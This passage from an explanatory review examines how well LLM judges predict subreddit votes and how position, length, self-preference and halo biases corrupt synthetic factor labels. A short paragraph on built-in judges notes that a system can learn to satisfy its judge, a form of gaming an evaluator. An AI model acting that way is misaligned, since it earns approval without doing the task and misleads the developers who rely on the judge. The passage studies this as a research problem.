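These annotators were also guessing, since their guidelines told them to ignore their own preferences and, if in doubt, to imagine a typical member of the community. The 69.8% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with outsiders about what a subreddit would prefer, and they could both be wrong. In one example, someone on r/Conservative asks for reliable news sources. The ordinary model recommends CNN and the *New York Times*, while the community-aware model recommends *National Review* and Fox News. All three annotators preferred the second answer, which someone who had never visited the forum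 could have chosen from its name.

The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Their average Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.36, and it ranged from 0.26 on r/povertyfinance to 0.58 on r/History. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the researchers assigned at least four people to each batch and kept the three who agreed most.

Some pairs were also easy to judge for reasons unrelated to community taste. Of the ordinary model's answers, 18.8% were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% of the community-aware model's. A judge can reject such an answer without knowing the subreddit, so these pairs probably raise both the agreement with GPT-4 and the community-aware model's win rate.

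GPT-4's predictions showed the largest improvement in the history group, but the human results there were mixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the history dataset or the model was too small for a clear improvement. That could explain the annotators' results, but not why GPT-4's were different. The choice of subreddits is unlikely to have caused the difference, because the two that the annotators judged, r/History and r/AskHistorians, supplied 80% of GPT-4's history questions. Chance could account for some of it, since the annotators judged only 60 history pairs. Inconsistency between annotators is not an obvious explanation, because their agreement was highest on r/History.

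### A test against recorded votes

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could predict subreddits' votes on comments. They prompted GPT-4o as Kumar and colleagues had prompted GPT-4, and counted how often it picked the comment with the higher score. They compared its accuracy with that of reward models trained on votes from 2022. The table gives the average accuracy over 45 randomly chosen subreddits.

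| Model | Votes from 2022 | Votes from January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 57.8% | Not tested |
| o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 56.3% | Not tested |
| Dialog-RPT, an ordinary reward model | 80.9% | 56.2% |
| ValueScope, which adds information about time | 83.7% | 68.0% |
| PrefPalette-Score, which adds attribute scores to the text | 84.0% | 68.0% |
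| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o predicted community preferences only slightly better than chance, getting 57.9% of pairs right, and reasoning didn't help. PrefPalette got 84.9% right. Li and colleagues describe PrefPalette as outperforming GPT-4o by 46.6%, which is a relative gain. The difference in accuracy is 27 percentage points.

The gap between GPT-4o and PrefPalette varied widely by subreddit. On r/NoStupidQuestions, GPT-4o scored 61% and PrefPalette 69%. On r/AskHistorians, where the rules are well known and quite explicit, GPT-4o scored 67%, its best result among the seven subreddits reported separately, but PrefPalette scored 92%. On r/AskOuija, GPT-4o scored 53% and PrefPalette 91%. r/AskOuija is a game in which users spell out answers one letter at a time, so its votes depend on conventions that have little to do with answer quality.

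These results also affect how to read the earlier win rates. Suppose GPT-4 had predicted votes on the models' answers with 57.9% accuracy, and had made errors equally often whichever model wrote the better answer. Then a model that the community preferred every time would have won only 57.9% of the comparisons. A measured win rate of 55% would mean that the community preferred that model's answers about 82% of the time, since 0.82 × 0.579 + 0.18 × 0.421 = 0.55. The win rates of 60% in politics and 62% in history would be impossible. So either the models' answers were easier to tell apart than real comments, which is plausible given the amount of gibberish, or GPT-4 systematically favoured something in the community-aware answers that the communities may not care about.

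### How PrefPalette uses attributes

PrefPalette combines votes with synthetic factor labels like those that make up the *Personalized Soups* data. Nine of its 19 attributes concern style and manners, such as formality, verbosity, sarcasm and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security, achievement and hedonism.

Li and colleagues first created comments that differ in one attribute. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had a large Llama 3 model rewrite every comment at five levels, such as from least to most supportive. The five versions of each comment make ten pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs per attribute. The version written at the higher level always counts as the winner, and no judge or person labels the pairs.

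A small model then learns to score each attribute from these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The 19 resulting predictors ranked new pairs correctly at least 98% of the time. But the same large model had written the new pairs in the same way, so the result shows that the predictors learned how the large model uses "supportive", which might differ slightly from how people use it.

The rewriting also doesn't isolate each attribute as well as intended. In the published example, the neutral version of a comment is two short, tidy sentences, while the most and least supportive versions are several times longer and much more informal. A predictor could learn some of these differences along with supportiveness.

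In the last step, a preference model learns from votes. It turns the post and the comment into a list of numbers, h, that represents their meaning. Each attribute predictor supplies a similar list, and the model adds a weighted sum of these to its own:

h_new = h + γ(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₁₉h₁₉)

The model learns γ, which sets how much the attributes count overall. The weights α sum to 1 and depend on the post and comment. To calculate them, the model gives each attribute a relevance score e and divides exp(e) by the sum of exp(e) over all attributes. With only three attributes and relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model converts h_new into a reward and learns to give the comment with more votes a higher reward. Training gradually withdraws the attribute information, so that developers can eventually run the model without the 19 predictors.

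### Which attributes matter in which community

Li and colleagues averaged the weights over each subreddit's comments to see which attributes the model relied on there.

| Subreddit | Highest weights | Lowest weights |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
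| r/femalefashionadvice | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/dataisbeautiful | Stimulation, empathy | Security, achievement |

Most of these results are plausible. Historians on Reddit write long answers, and people go to r/RoastMe to be insulted. It is less obvious why empathy would matter on a forum about charts. A high weight shows only that the model used the attribute, not whether the community rewards or punishes it, so a forum whose members hate sarcasm could also have a high weight for sarcasm.

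To check the predicted direction, four trained annotators compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments on each of three attributes. Their ratings for stimulation correlated 0.10 with the votes, while those for security and power correlated −0.04 and −0.06. Comment length, a proxy for verbosity, correlated 0.12. The order is as predicted, but with 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.10 is about the size of its standard error. Even if that correlation is real, stimulation would account for about 1% of the variation in votes.

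The attributes improved accuracy only slightly. Without them, the model scored 83.7%, the same as ValueScope, the best of the other methods. Adding the nine attributes for style and manners raised this to 84.5%, adding the ten values raised it to 84.4%, and adding all 19 raised it to 84.9%, a gain of 1.2 points. The gain was larger in some communities, such as r/humor, where the style attributes added 4.5 points.

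The attributes may still matter to votes despite this small gain. The model without them is also given the comments, and it can learn from votes that r/humor users like jokes without a humour attribute. None of the versions compared predicts votes from the attributes alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the factor labels can explain by themselves. The result suggests that once a developer has plenty of a community's votes, synthetic factor labels add little to the accuracy of predictions. Their main benefit is then that they may help explain the model's choices.

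### What the trained models had that GPT-4o lacked

The 27-point gap arises because the trained models had learned from votes in the same communities, with thousands of pairs for each, while GPT-4o had no examples. A person who had read 10,000 scored comments from r/AskOuija would also predict its votes better than someone who had only read its name. The comparison therefore shows what a developer gains by using votes, but not how well GPT-4o could have done with some of the same information.

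Information about time gave most of the trained models a further advantage. Adding it raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.7%, more than twice the gain from the 19 attributes. Timing affects votes regardless of what a comment says, so this improvement may have little to do with what the community likes. But the ordinary reward model beat GPT-4o by 23 points without this information, so time can explain only a small part of the gap.

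The trained models did much worse on the January 2023 data, though their training data ended only in December 2022. PrefPalette's accuracy dropped by almost 16 points and the ordinary reward model's by almost 25, to 56.2%, slightly below what GPT-4o scored on the 2022 votes. Communities' tastes don't usually change that much in a month. The models may have learned about particular topics, running jokes or events of 2022 that were no longer relevant. Or the January comments' scores may have been unreliable. Li and colleagues collected their data that month, so many of the comments may have been only days old and still gaining votes.

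The researchers didn't test GPT-4o on the January pairs, where it might also have done worse. If it had stayed at about 58%, PrefPalette's advantage would have been 11 points instead of 27. The 11-point figure is probably a better estimate of the advantage for a developer who trains a model on past votes and uses it on new posts.

Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach. Comment scores depend partly on herding and luck, and no one has rerun the same thread to see whether the same comment would win again. The limit also depends on how the pairs were chosen. Kumar and colleagues' reward models, trained on ComPRed, got 63% to 66% right, although they were larger than PrefPalette's. ComPRed contains only questions and limits differences in length, whereas PrefPalette's pairs come from all kinds of posts, and the paper's description of them mentions only that the winner had more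 votes. If GPT-4o also scored 58% on ComPRed's pairs, it would be 5 to 8 points behind the trained models.

### Judges with examples from the community

A few later studies gave judges more information about the community. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used up to 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half from the top 5% of their subreddit by score and half from below the 70th percentile. The judge classified each comment separately as in the top 5% or not.

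The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random ordinary one (chance is 0.5). For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of its accuracy on popular comments and its accuracy on ordinary ones, so GPT-4o's 0.58 is close to its result in PrefPalette.

| Model | Comment alone | With three scored examples | With subreddit description and parent comment |
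|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on votes | 0.65 | Not tested | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on votes | 0.64 | Not tested | 0.70 |

Three example comments from the same community helped GPT-4o a little and didn't help the other two judges. Three comments show little about a forum, so 50 or 500 might still help. Including the parent comment (the one being replied to) helped every model, especially the small trained ones. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three judges and the only reasoning model, did worst.

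With plain prompts, the judges missed over 80% of the popular comments. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the models applying the same general idea of quality to every forum. In the 150 GPT-4o errors they examined, the model had often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only members would understand. It had also accepted comments on expert forums that sounded authoritative but were wrong. This explains many of the individual errors convincingly, but the wording of the prompt probably contributed too. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, which implies that the answer should usually be no, but in this test the right answer was yes half the time.

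ModernBERT, a small text model trained on each community's votes, had the best AUROC at 0.74. However, it returns a probability while the judges return a yes or no, and graded scores usually give a higher AUROC. The trained Gemma and Qwen models are therefore a fairer comparison with GPT-4o. They scored 6 or 7 points higher than GPT-4o with the comment alone and 8 or 9 points higher with the extra context.

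A single ModernBERT trained on all 15 communities reached 0.73, almost the same as separate models for each. Much of what a model learns from votes may therefore be common to many communities. But each separate model had far less data, and the pooled model could often have recognised the subreddit from the comment. The original Dialog-RPT, trained on Reddit votes in general, reached only 0.59, so training on votes from the community in question seems to help, even if they are mixed with votes from others.

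*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave judges a much richer description. GPT-4o summarised a subreddit's 50 most popular posts and the style of discussion in the thread, and each judge then chose the community's favourite from about four comments. The test covers 6,919 communities. GPT-4o was right 38.6% of the time, Grok-4 37.3%, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, 40.3%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. If a judge were equally likely to confuse the favourite with each of the other three comments, 38.6% would correspond to about 65% accuracy on pairs. That is higher than GPT-4o's result in PrefPalette, but the comments in each set were chosen to range from unpopular to popular, which should make the favourite easier to find.

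More detail also helped judges in this study, who did worst with only basic facts about the subreddit, better with the summary and best with the raw discussions. They were less accurate on small communities than on popular ones, and small communities are also where a developer is likely to have the fewest votes to train on.

The same study shows that recognising a community is different from knowing what it likes. GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84% of the time when it saw a question, the answers and how the community had divided its votes. The question's subject probably made many communities easy to identify, but a judge can know that a question comes from a fountain pen forum without knowing which answer its members will upvote.

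### A forum where judges come closer

Judges did much better on short stories. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to a prompt. Every story had at least ten upvotes, and the winner of each pair had to be posted later and lead by at least 25% of its own votes. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time. Among models not trained on story pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, picking the winner 73% of the time, while smaller open models scored 56% to 60%. The best models trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%.

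The 5-point gap is far smaller than the 27-point gap in PrefPalette. Fein and colleagues helped the judges by choosing the best of five prompts on a separate sample, but the subject probably matters more. Readers of r/WritingPrompts vote for surprising, funny and well-told stories, and a capable model has been trained on plenty of fiction and criticism that values the same qualities. A general idea of quality is therefore much more useful for predicting votes there than on r/AskOuija.

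The choice of training pairs also affects accuracy. Fein and colleagues trained the same small model on three versions of their data and tested each on the same story pairs. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With that rule but no balancing of length, it reached 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Accuracy was highest with the fully filtered data, which was by far the smallest set. Votes are therefore not automatically a better training signal than a judge's labels, since a model trained on poorly filtered votes would have done worse on this test than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with no training on this data.

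Writing out their reasoning lowered the trained judges' accuracy from 78% to 72%. These judges had learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, and Fein and colleagues think the explanations added noise. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train judges with rewards instead. A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck, so rewarding only correct verdicts may also reinforce bad arguments. They therefore also reward judges for covering the points human critics would raise. The training data included LitBench's pairs, and the method improved two open models on LitBench and six other tests. This suggests that judges predict votes better when they learn what to reason about, but it doesn't show that reasoning beats a direct verdict.

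The best-known judges in these studies, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini, date from 2024 and 2025. None of the studies tests how well a leading proprietary model from 2026 predicts votes. Such models may well do better, especially if the prompt includes hundreds of scored comments from the community. But general ability hasn't reliably predicted how well models do this so far, since GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o and o3-mini did no better.

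## Where judge labels go wrong

A judge may predict a subreddit's votes badly because it has too little information about the community. But judges also make errors that more information wouldn't prevent. A verdict can depend on which answer came first, which was longer, or which sounded more like the judge's own writing. A judge's overall assessment of an answer can also affect its verdict on a single factor. This last error is probably the most serious for factor labels, because labels for "friendly" and "informative" are of little use if both just reflect that overall assessment.

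### The order of the answers

A researcher can measure the effect of answer order by having the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. For example, GPT-4 might have to pick the friendlier answer in each of 100 pairs, with no ties allowed.

| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Pairs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 38 | X won in both orders |
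| Y | Y | 32 | Y won in both orders |
| X | Y | 24 | Whichever answer came first won |
| Y | X | 6 | Whichever answer came second won |

The verdict changed on 30 of the 100 pairs when the answers were swapped, a swap error of 30%. The judge favoured the first position in 24 of those pairs and the second in 6. If the researcher had judged each pair only once, in random order, those 30 labels would have been random, and about 15 would have been wrong, assuming one answer in each pair is friendlier. The 70 stable labels can also be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

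Current judges still have this problem with close pairs like those in *Personalized Soups*. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer, so the two versions in each pair differed only in the position of the ad. When the two versions were swapped, eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 31% of their verdicts on average, and the most stable model changed 24%. These figures count a switch between a tie and a win as a change. Zheng and colleagues had found the same problem with GPT-4 in 2023.

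Some of these changes may be random rather than caused by the order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a judgement at temperature 1 changed the verdict 13.6% of the time on average. Researchers should therefore also repeat some pairs in the same order and compare how often the verdict changes with and without the swap. About 28% of the questions in the paper had high rates of random change, and it estimates that each of these needs at least 15 repetitions for a dependable result.

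*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shuffles the answers, which prevents one position from winning systematically but leaves the individual labels just as unstable. Averaging the verdicts from both orders works better, though it takes twice as many judge calls. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this with 50 open models on eight sets of human-labelled pairs. Mean accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.5%, and accuracy on one easy set rose from 69.0% to 81.5%.

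A researcher who only needs average preferences can estimate the effect of order instead. Ai and colleagues add a constant δ to the Bradley–Terry formula. Leaving out ties, it becomes:

P(first answer wins) = σ(r_first − r_second + δ)

If δ, the advantage of coming first, is 0.5, the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. A researcher who knows δ can remove this advantage from the estimated rewards, but can't use the formula to identify which individual labels were wrong.

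### Length and style

Judges often label longer or more polished answers as better. People may prefer those answers too, so a researcher has to compare the judge's labels with people's labels on the same pairs and control for length.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. Averaging lowered the judges' accuracy from 48.3%, because their preference for a position had hidden part of their preference for longer answers. Ordinary labels will contain far fewer such errors, because these pairs were designed to mislead and the same judges scored a median of 89% on the easy part of the benchmark.

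The judges' internal activations contained better information than their verdicts. A small classifier trained on these activations with human labels chose correctly 84.6% of the time, and still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't always mean that the model lacked the information to identify the better answer.

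Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared human and model judgments of ordinary answers. They used 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with choices from 102 researchers, and had four open models judge the same pairs in both orders. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the others, including length, stay the same. The table shows this change in percentage points when an answer's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

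| Feature | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, no clear effect for Gemma and Qwen |
| Greater length | −1.2, possibly chance | Strongly positive for Gemma and Qwen, negligible for Skywork |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | Much larger than for people |

Two of the judges clearly preferred longer answers, but people did not. The judges also rewarded varied sources more than people did, even though the judges couldn't open the sources and people could. The judges may have been responding to how well researched an answer looked. In a smaller set of 169 pairs, people again preferred fewer but more varied citations.

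Asking a judge to ignore length doesn't seem to help much. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence against length bias to the prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Skywork didn't favour long answers, possibly because it was the only one of the four judges trained specifically as a reward model.

Detailed marking instructions can help more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small models graded exam answers using a rubric that listed what a good answer contains and how many points each part was worth. They showed no length bias and gave the same scores as expensive models. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. But nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it included, and "friendly" has no official answer. A developer could still define the factor more fully, for example by stating whether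 jokes or extra length count as friendly.

### Text like the judge's own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text from related models. Mukherjee and Sitaram list it among the documented biases of LLM judges. A high win rate for the judge's own answers doesn't prove self-preference, because those answers may be better. If people choose them in 55% of pairs and the judge chooses them in 65% of the same pairs, the 10-point difference is a better measure of self-preference, provided that length and other style differences don't explain it.

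The risk is greater when the same model or a related one produces several parts of a dataset, as GPT-4o did for ELIP and GPT-4 Turbo did for the context data by Pitis and colleagues. If such a model associates friendliness with a narrow style, it will write answers in that style and then rate the closest matches highest, and no step in the process would expose the mistake.

In *Personalized Soups*, Tulu-30B wrote both answers, so GPT-4 couldn't favour one writer over another, but it could still favour the answer that sounded more like GPT-4. The comparison with crowdworkers can't rule this out, because it covered only the finished models. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a related problem in search systems and other software with built-in judges. Such a system can learn to satisfy its judge, which makes the judge useful inside the system but unreliable for evaluating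 it.

A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge and a writer from different model families. A good rubric may also help, since the exam graders showed no bias towards their own family.

### Leakage between factors

Psychologists have known since the 1920s about the halo effect, the tendency of people who rate others on several traits to let one strong impression influence every score. LLM judges do something similar, often mixing up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this as a failure of discriminant validity, which requires that measures of different things not correlate too strongly.

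A simple model shows when leakage produces a wrong factor label. Suppose a judge's score for friendliness is the answer's true friendliness plus λ times its general quality. Answer Y is friendlier than answer X by 1 point, but X is better overall by 3 points. On the judge's scale, Y leads by:

1 − 3λ

With λ = 0.2, Y still leads by 0.4 and gets the label. With λ = 0.5, X leads by 0.5 and the label is wrong. The label flips once λ exceeds 1/3. If Y had been friendlier by 5 points instead of 1, the label would flip only once λ exceeded 5/3. Leakage therefore causes wrong labels mostly for pairs that are close on the factor, as many in *Personalized Soups* probably are.

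Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for leakage on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion they chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They then considered how much each criterion should count and gave an overall verdict. The prompt told them not to mix criteria.

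The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria (1 would mean that both put everything in the same order). The five criteria therefore provided little more information than one.

Such correlations alone don't prove leakage, because good answers are often good in several ways. The models in this test ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably does badly on nearly every criterion. The criteria also overlapped, so some of what looks like leakage was already in their definitions. The prompt included guidance that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness, and its definition of correctness included following the user's style instructions.

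Leakage also affects some factors more than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgements on the same benchmark. Factor analysis found that correctness, completeness and style all closely followed one underlying quality, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 (a loading works much like a correlation). Conciseness and safety barely followed it, with loadings of −0.10 and 0.10. GPT-4o may have kept conciseness separate because it is easy to see from an answer's length. If GPT-4 behaved similarly in *Personalized Soups*, its labels for "concise" are probably less affected by other qualities than its labels for "friendly".

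Researchers can try to remove genuine differences in quality before measuring the correlation between traits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this for essay scores on several traits. The raw correlations were high for both the judges (0.48 to 0.79) and trained human raters (0.54 to 0.74). After a statistical model accounted for general differences between essays, the judges' average correlation fell to 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. The human raters' correlations fell to between 0 and 0.26, but were between 0.36 and 0.59 when the researchers fitted the model to the judges and people together. So this correction probably removes much of the correlation that could be mistaken for a halo effect, but it doesn't show whether judges have a stronger halo effect than people.

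#### How much of the verdict the factors explain

Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own factor scores. They fitted the formula:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, the fs are the scores on the five criteria, the βs are the best-fitting weights, and ε is the error. R² is the share of the variation in o that the formula explains. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interacted, but it explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation.

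| Judge | Share of the overall verdict explained (second version) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

A low share means the verdict depended on something outside the five scores, or on chance. Feuer and colleagues take a low share as evidence that the judges didn't follow their rubric. That is a fair reading for much of the gap, but there are other causes. In the prompt, the researchers told judges to adjust the weights to each question, but the formula uses the same weights for every question. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, they also couldn't extract 8% to 40% of the factor verdicts, depending on the setting, and recorded them as "no preference".

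A high R² isn't enough either, because a judge that copied its overall verdict onto every criterion would have an R² of 100% and the worst possible leakage. Developers therefore need to read the two measures together, looking for factor scores that differ from each other and still explain most of the verdict.

Averaging can hide these problems. When Feuer and colleagues used the benchmark's final ranking of models instead of individual verdicts, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue that the ranking method makes noisy judgements look stable. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels random errors but not leakage. The ranking also covers only about a dozen models, so a formula with five weights would probably fit it well anyway.

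#### Asking about one factor at a time

An obvious remedy is to ask about each factor in a separate prompt, so the judge doesn't see its other verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does this by default to avoid halo effects, and Jang and colleagues also did it.

Asking a judge about each factor separately may not be enough, because its general assessment of an answer can affect its verdict even if it doesn't write that assessment down. When Feuer and colleagues asked about correctness, conciseness and style separately, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that asking about everything at once didn't cause the problems they had found.

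In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether LLM judges confuse one quality with another. They designed 18 kinds of change to a text, each aimed at a particular quality, and checked how the judges' scores responded. Human annotators checked that the changes had the intended effect. The judges confused criteria even when given clear and consistent definitions. A developer could apply this test to *Personalized Soups* by putting a factual error into a friendly answer while keeping its tone. If GPT-4 then rated the answer less friendly, the drop would be leakage from accuracy into friendliness, not a real correlation between the two qualities.

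### What moves human and model choices

Even perfectly separate factor labels don't measure how much each factor matters to people. Researchers have estimated this from choices people had already made.

*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined which features influenced people's preferences in 5,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and simpler programs labelled each summary's features, such as its length, whether it was fluent and how many invented facts it contained. When people preferred one summary, the researchers counted a win for each feature found only in that summary over each feature found only in the other. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each feature's strength from these wins. The features people liked most varied more between tasks than those they liked least, which were excessive brevity, straying from the main point and invented facts.

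When a summary wins, the league credits all of its features, including any that people disliked, and relies on a large number of comparisons to average out the errors. GPT-4 also supplied many of the features, so the strength of "fluent" depends on which summaries GPT-4 calls fluent.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, applied the idea to models as well as people. Their score for a factor is:

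(C − D) / (C + D + T)

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. If the longer response wins 70 of 100 pairs and loses 30, length scores 0.4. The researchers ranked the factors by these scores for people and for eight models, on three datasets that included votes from the subreddit r/AskAcademia.

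The best model's scores correlated 0.822 with people's when models judged existing responses, but the best correlation was only 0.289 when models wrote responses meant to deserve marks from 1 to 5. In summaries, the version GPT-4o meant to be better was longer in about 99% of pairs (a score of 0.978 for length). People cared more about whether a summary kept the purpose and formality of the original. They also slightly disliked new words, which GPT-4o used more of in its "better" versions.

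This is a reason for caution with datasets that take their labels from a writing instruction, such as RMBoost, because an instruction to "write a better response" may mostly produce a longer one. The high correlation for judging is more encouraging, but it concerns the importance of factors across a whole dataset, not the accuracy of individual labels.

#### Shared judgements, different priorities

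*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how a judge compares two responses on each attribute from how much that attribute counts in its overall choice. The study had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, asking about one attribute at a time and showing the responses in both orders. On average, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same overall winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These averages leave out two judges with severe position bias and all comparisons whose result changed with the order, so they probably exclude many of the hardest cases.

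The high average agreement seems to contradict Feuer and colleagues, but it includes attributes on which a judge's overall opinion may well have strongly influenced its verdicts. Such influence should make judges who chose different winners disagree on the attributes too. Among these judges, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where random verdicts would give about 50%. A judge may prefer an answer because it seems accurate, or call an answer accurate because it prefers that answer, and these figures fit both explanations.

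Model judges can also agree with each other about friendliness and all be wrong by human standards. Seven people who judged 23 selected cases showed the same pattern, agreeing more on attributes (92.3%) than on the overall winner (62.1%). These figures don't measure how often people and models agree.

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities by finding the weights that best predicted its overall choices from its attribute judgements. The weights were stable for each judge, with a reliability of at least 0.91 across splits of the data, but correlated only 0.61 between judges. One version of Google's Gemma gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and an older version gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Hou and colleagues' four judges also differed, with only Skywork strongly penalising extra citations.

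Replacing each judge's own weights with weights fitted to the target dataset's labels raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset whose labels were easy to predict from style, the gain was 4.0 points. A single set of weights wouldn't have worked for every dataset, because wordiness counted in favour of a response in one and against it in another.

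This is good evidence that synthetic factor labels can contain useful information even when the judge's overall preference is wrong for the audience. Some of the target labels came from AI judges or benchmark rules, so the gain does not purely reflect better agreement with people. Reweighting also doesn't change the attribute judgements, so any leakage in them remains.

### Why more judges may not help

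If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 60% of the time, so paying for the other six judges doesn't improve accuracy.

LLMAdBench shows how errors that judges share can limit a vote among them. People compared two positions for an ad by answering six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. They could call the two equal, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Ai and colleagues tested how well eight judges predicted these answers. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with DPO on human choices and tested it on conversations it hadn't seen.

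| Model | Ad marked as sponsored | Ad not marked |
|---|---|---|
| The eight judges | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The majority vote of the eight judges was also significantly less accurate than the trained Qwen3-8B, whether or not the ad was marked.

The judges' average kappa with each other was about 0.4, and a vote can cancel some of their scattered errors. But it can't correct the strong preference nearly all of them shared for putting the ad at the end of the answer. People also liked the ad best at the end when it was marked as sponsored, but when it wasn't marked, they preferred it late in the answer, before the end. Seven of the eight judges favoured the end in both cases, and the eighth, Mistral Large 3, did so only when the ad was marked.

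Judges from the same model family are especially poor checks on each other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that, after adjustment for differences in how judges used the scale, those from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Five related judges therefore provide less information than five independent ones. Mixing families isn't a complete solution, since it didn't reduce the number of judges the researchers needed for reliable scores, and the eight judges in LLMAdBench came from eight different companies.

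The trained model, Qwen3-8B, beat the best single judge by only 2.4 points when the ad was marked and 5.4 points when it wasn't, and it still got nearly half the answers wrong. Many of the pairs were probably so close that people's choices were partly arbitrary. People's average preferences for each position were very stable across two halves of the data, but that doesn't make each individual choice predictable. Qwen3-8B had been the weakest model before training, so its advantage came from training on the human choices and not from greater general ability.

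## What models learn from synthetic factor labels

A reward model learns from a judge's mistakes as well as its correct labels. Random mistakes weaken the preference it learns, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern as an additional preference that nobody stated.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose GPT-4 labels 200 pairs of answers for friendliness. The friendlier answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. GPT-4 gets 40 labels wrong, either at random or mostly because it favours long answers.

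| | Errors when the friendlier answer is longer | Errors when it is shorter | Learned reward for friendliness | Learned reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Errors that favour length | 5 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 1.78 | 1.16 |

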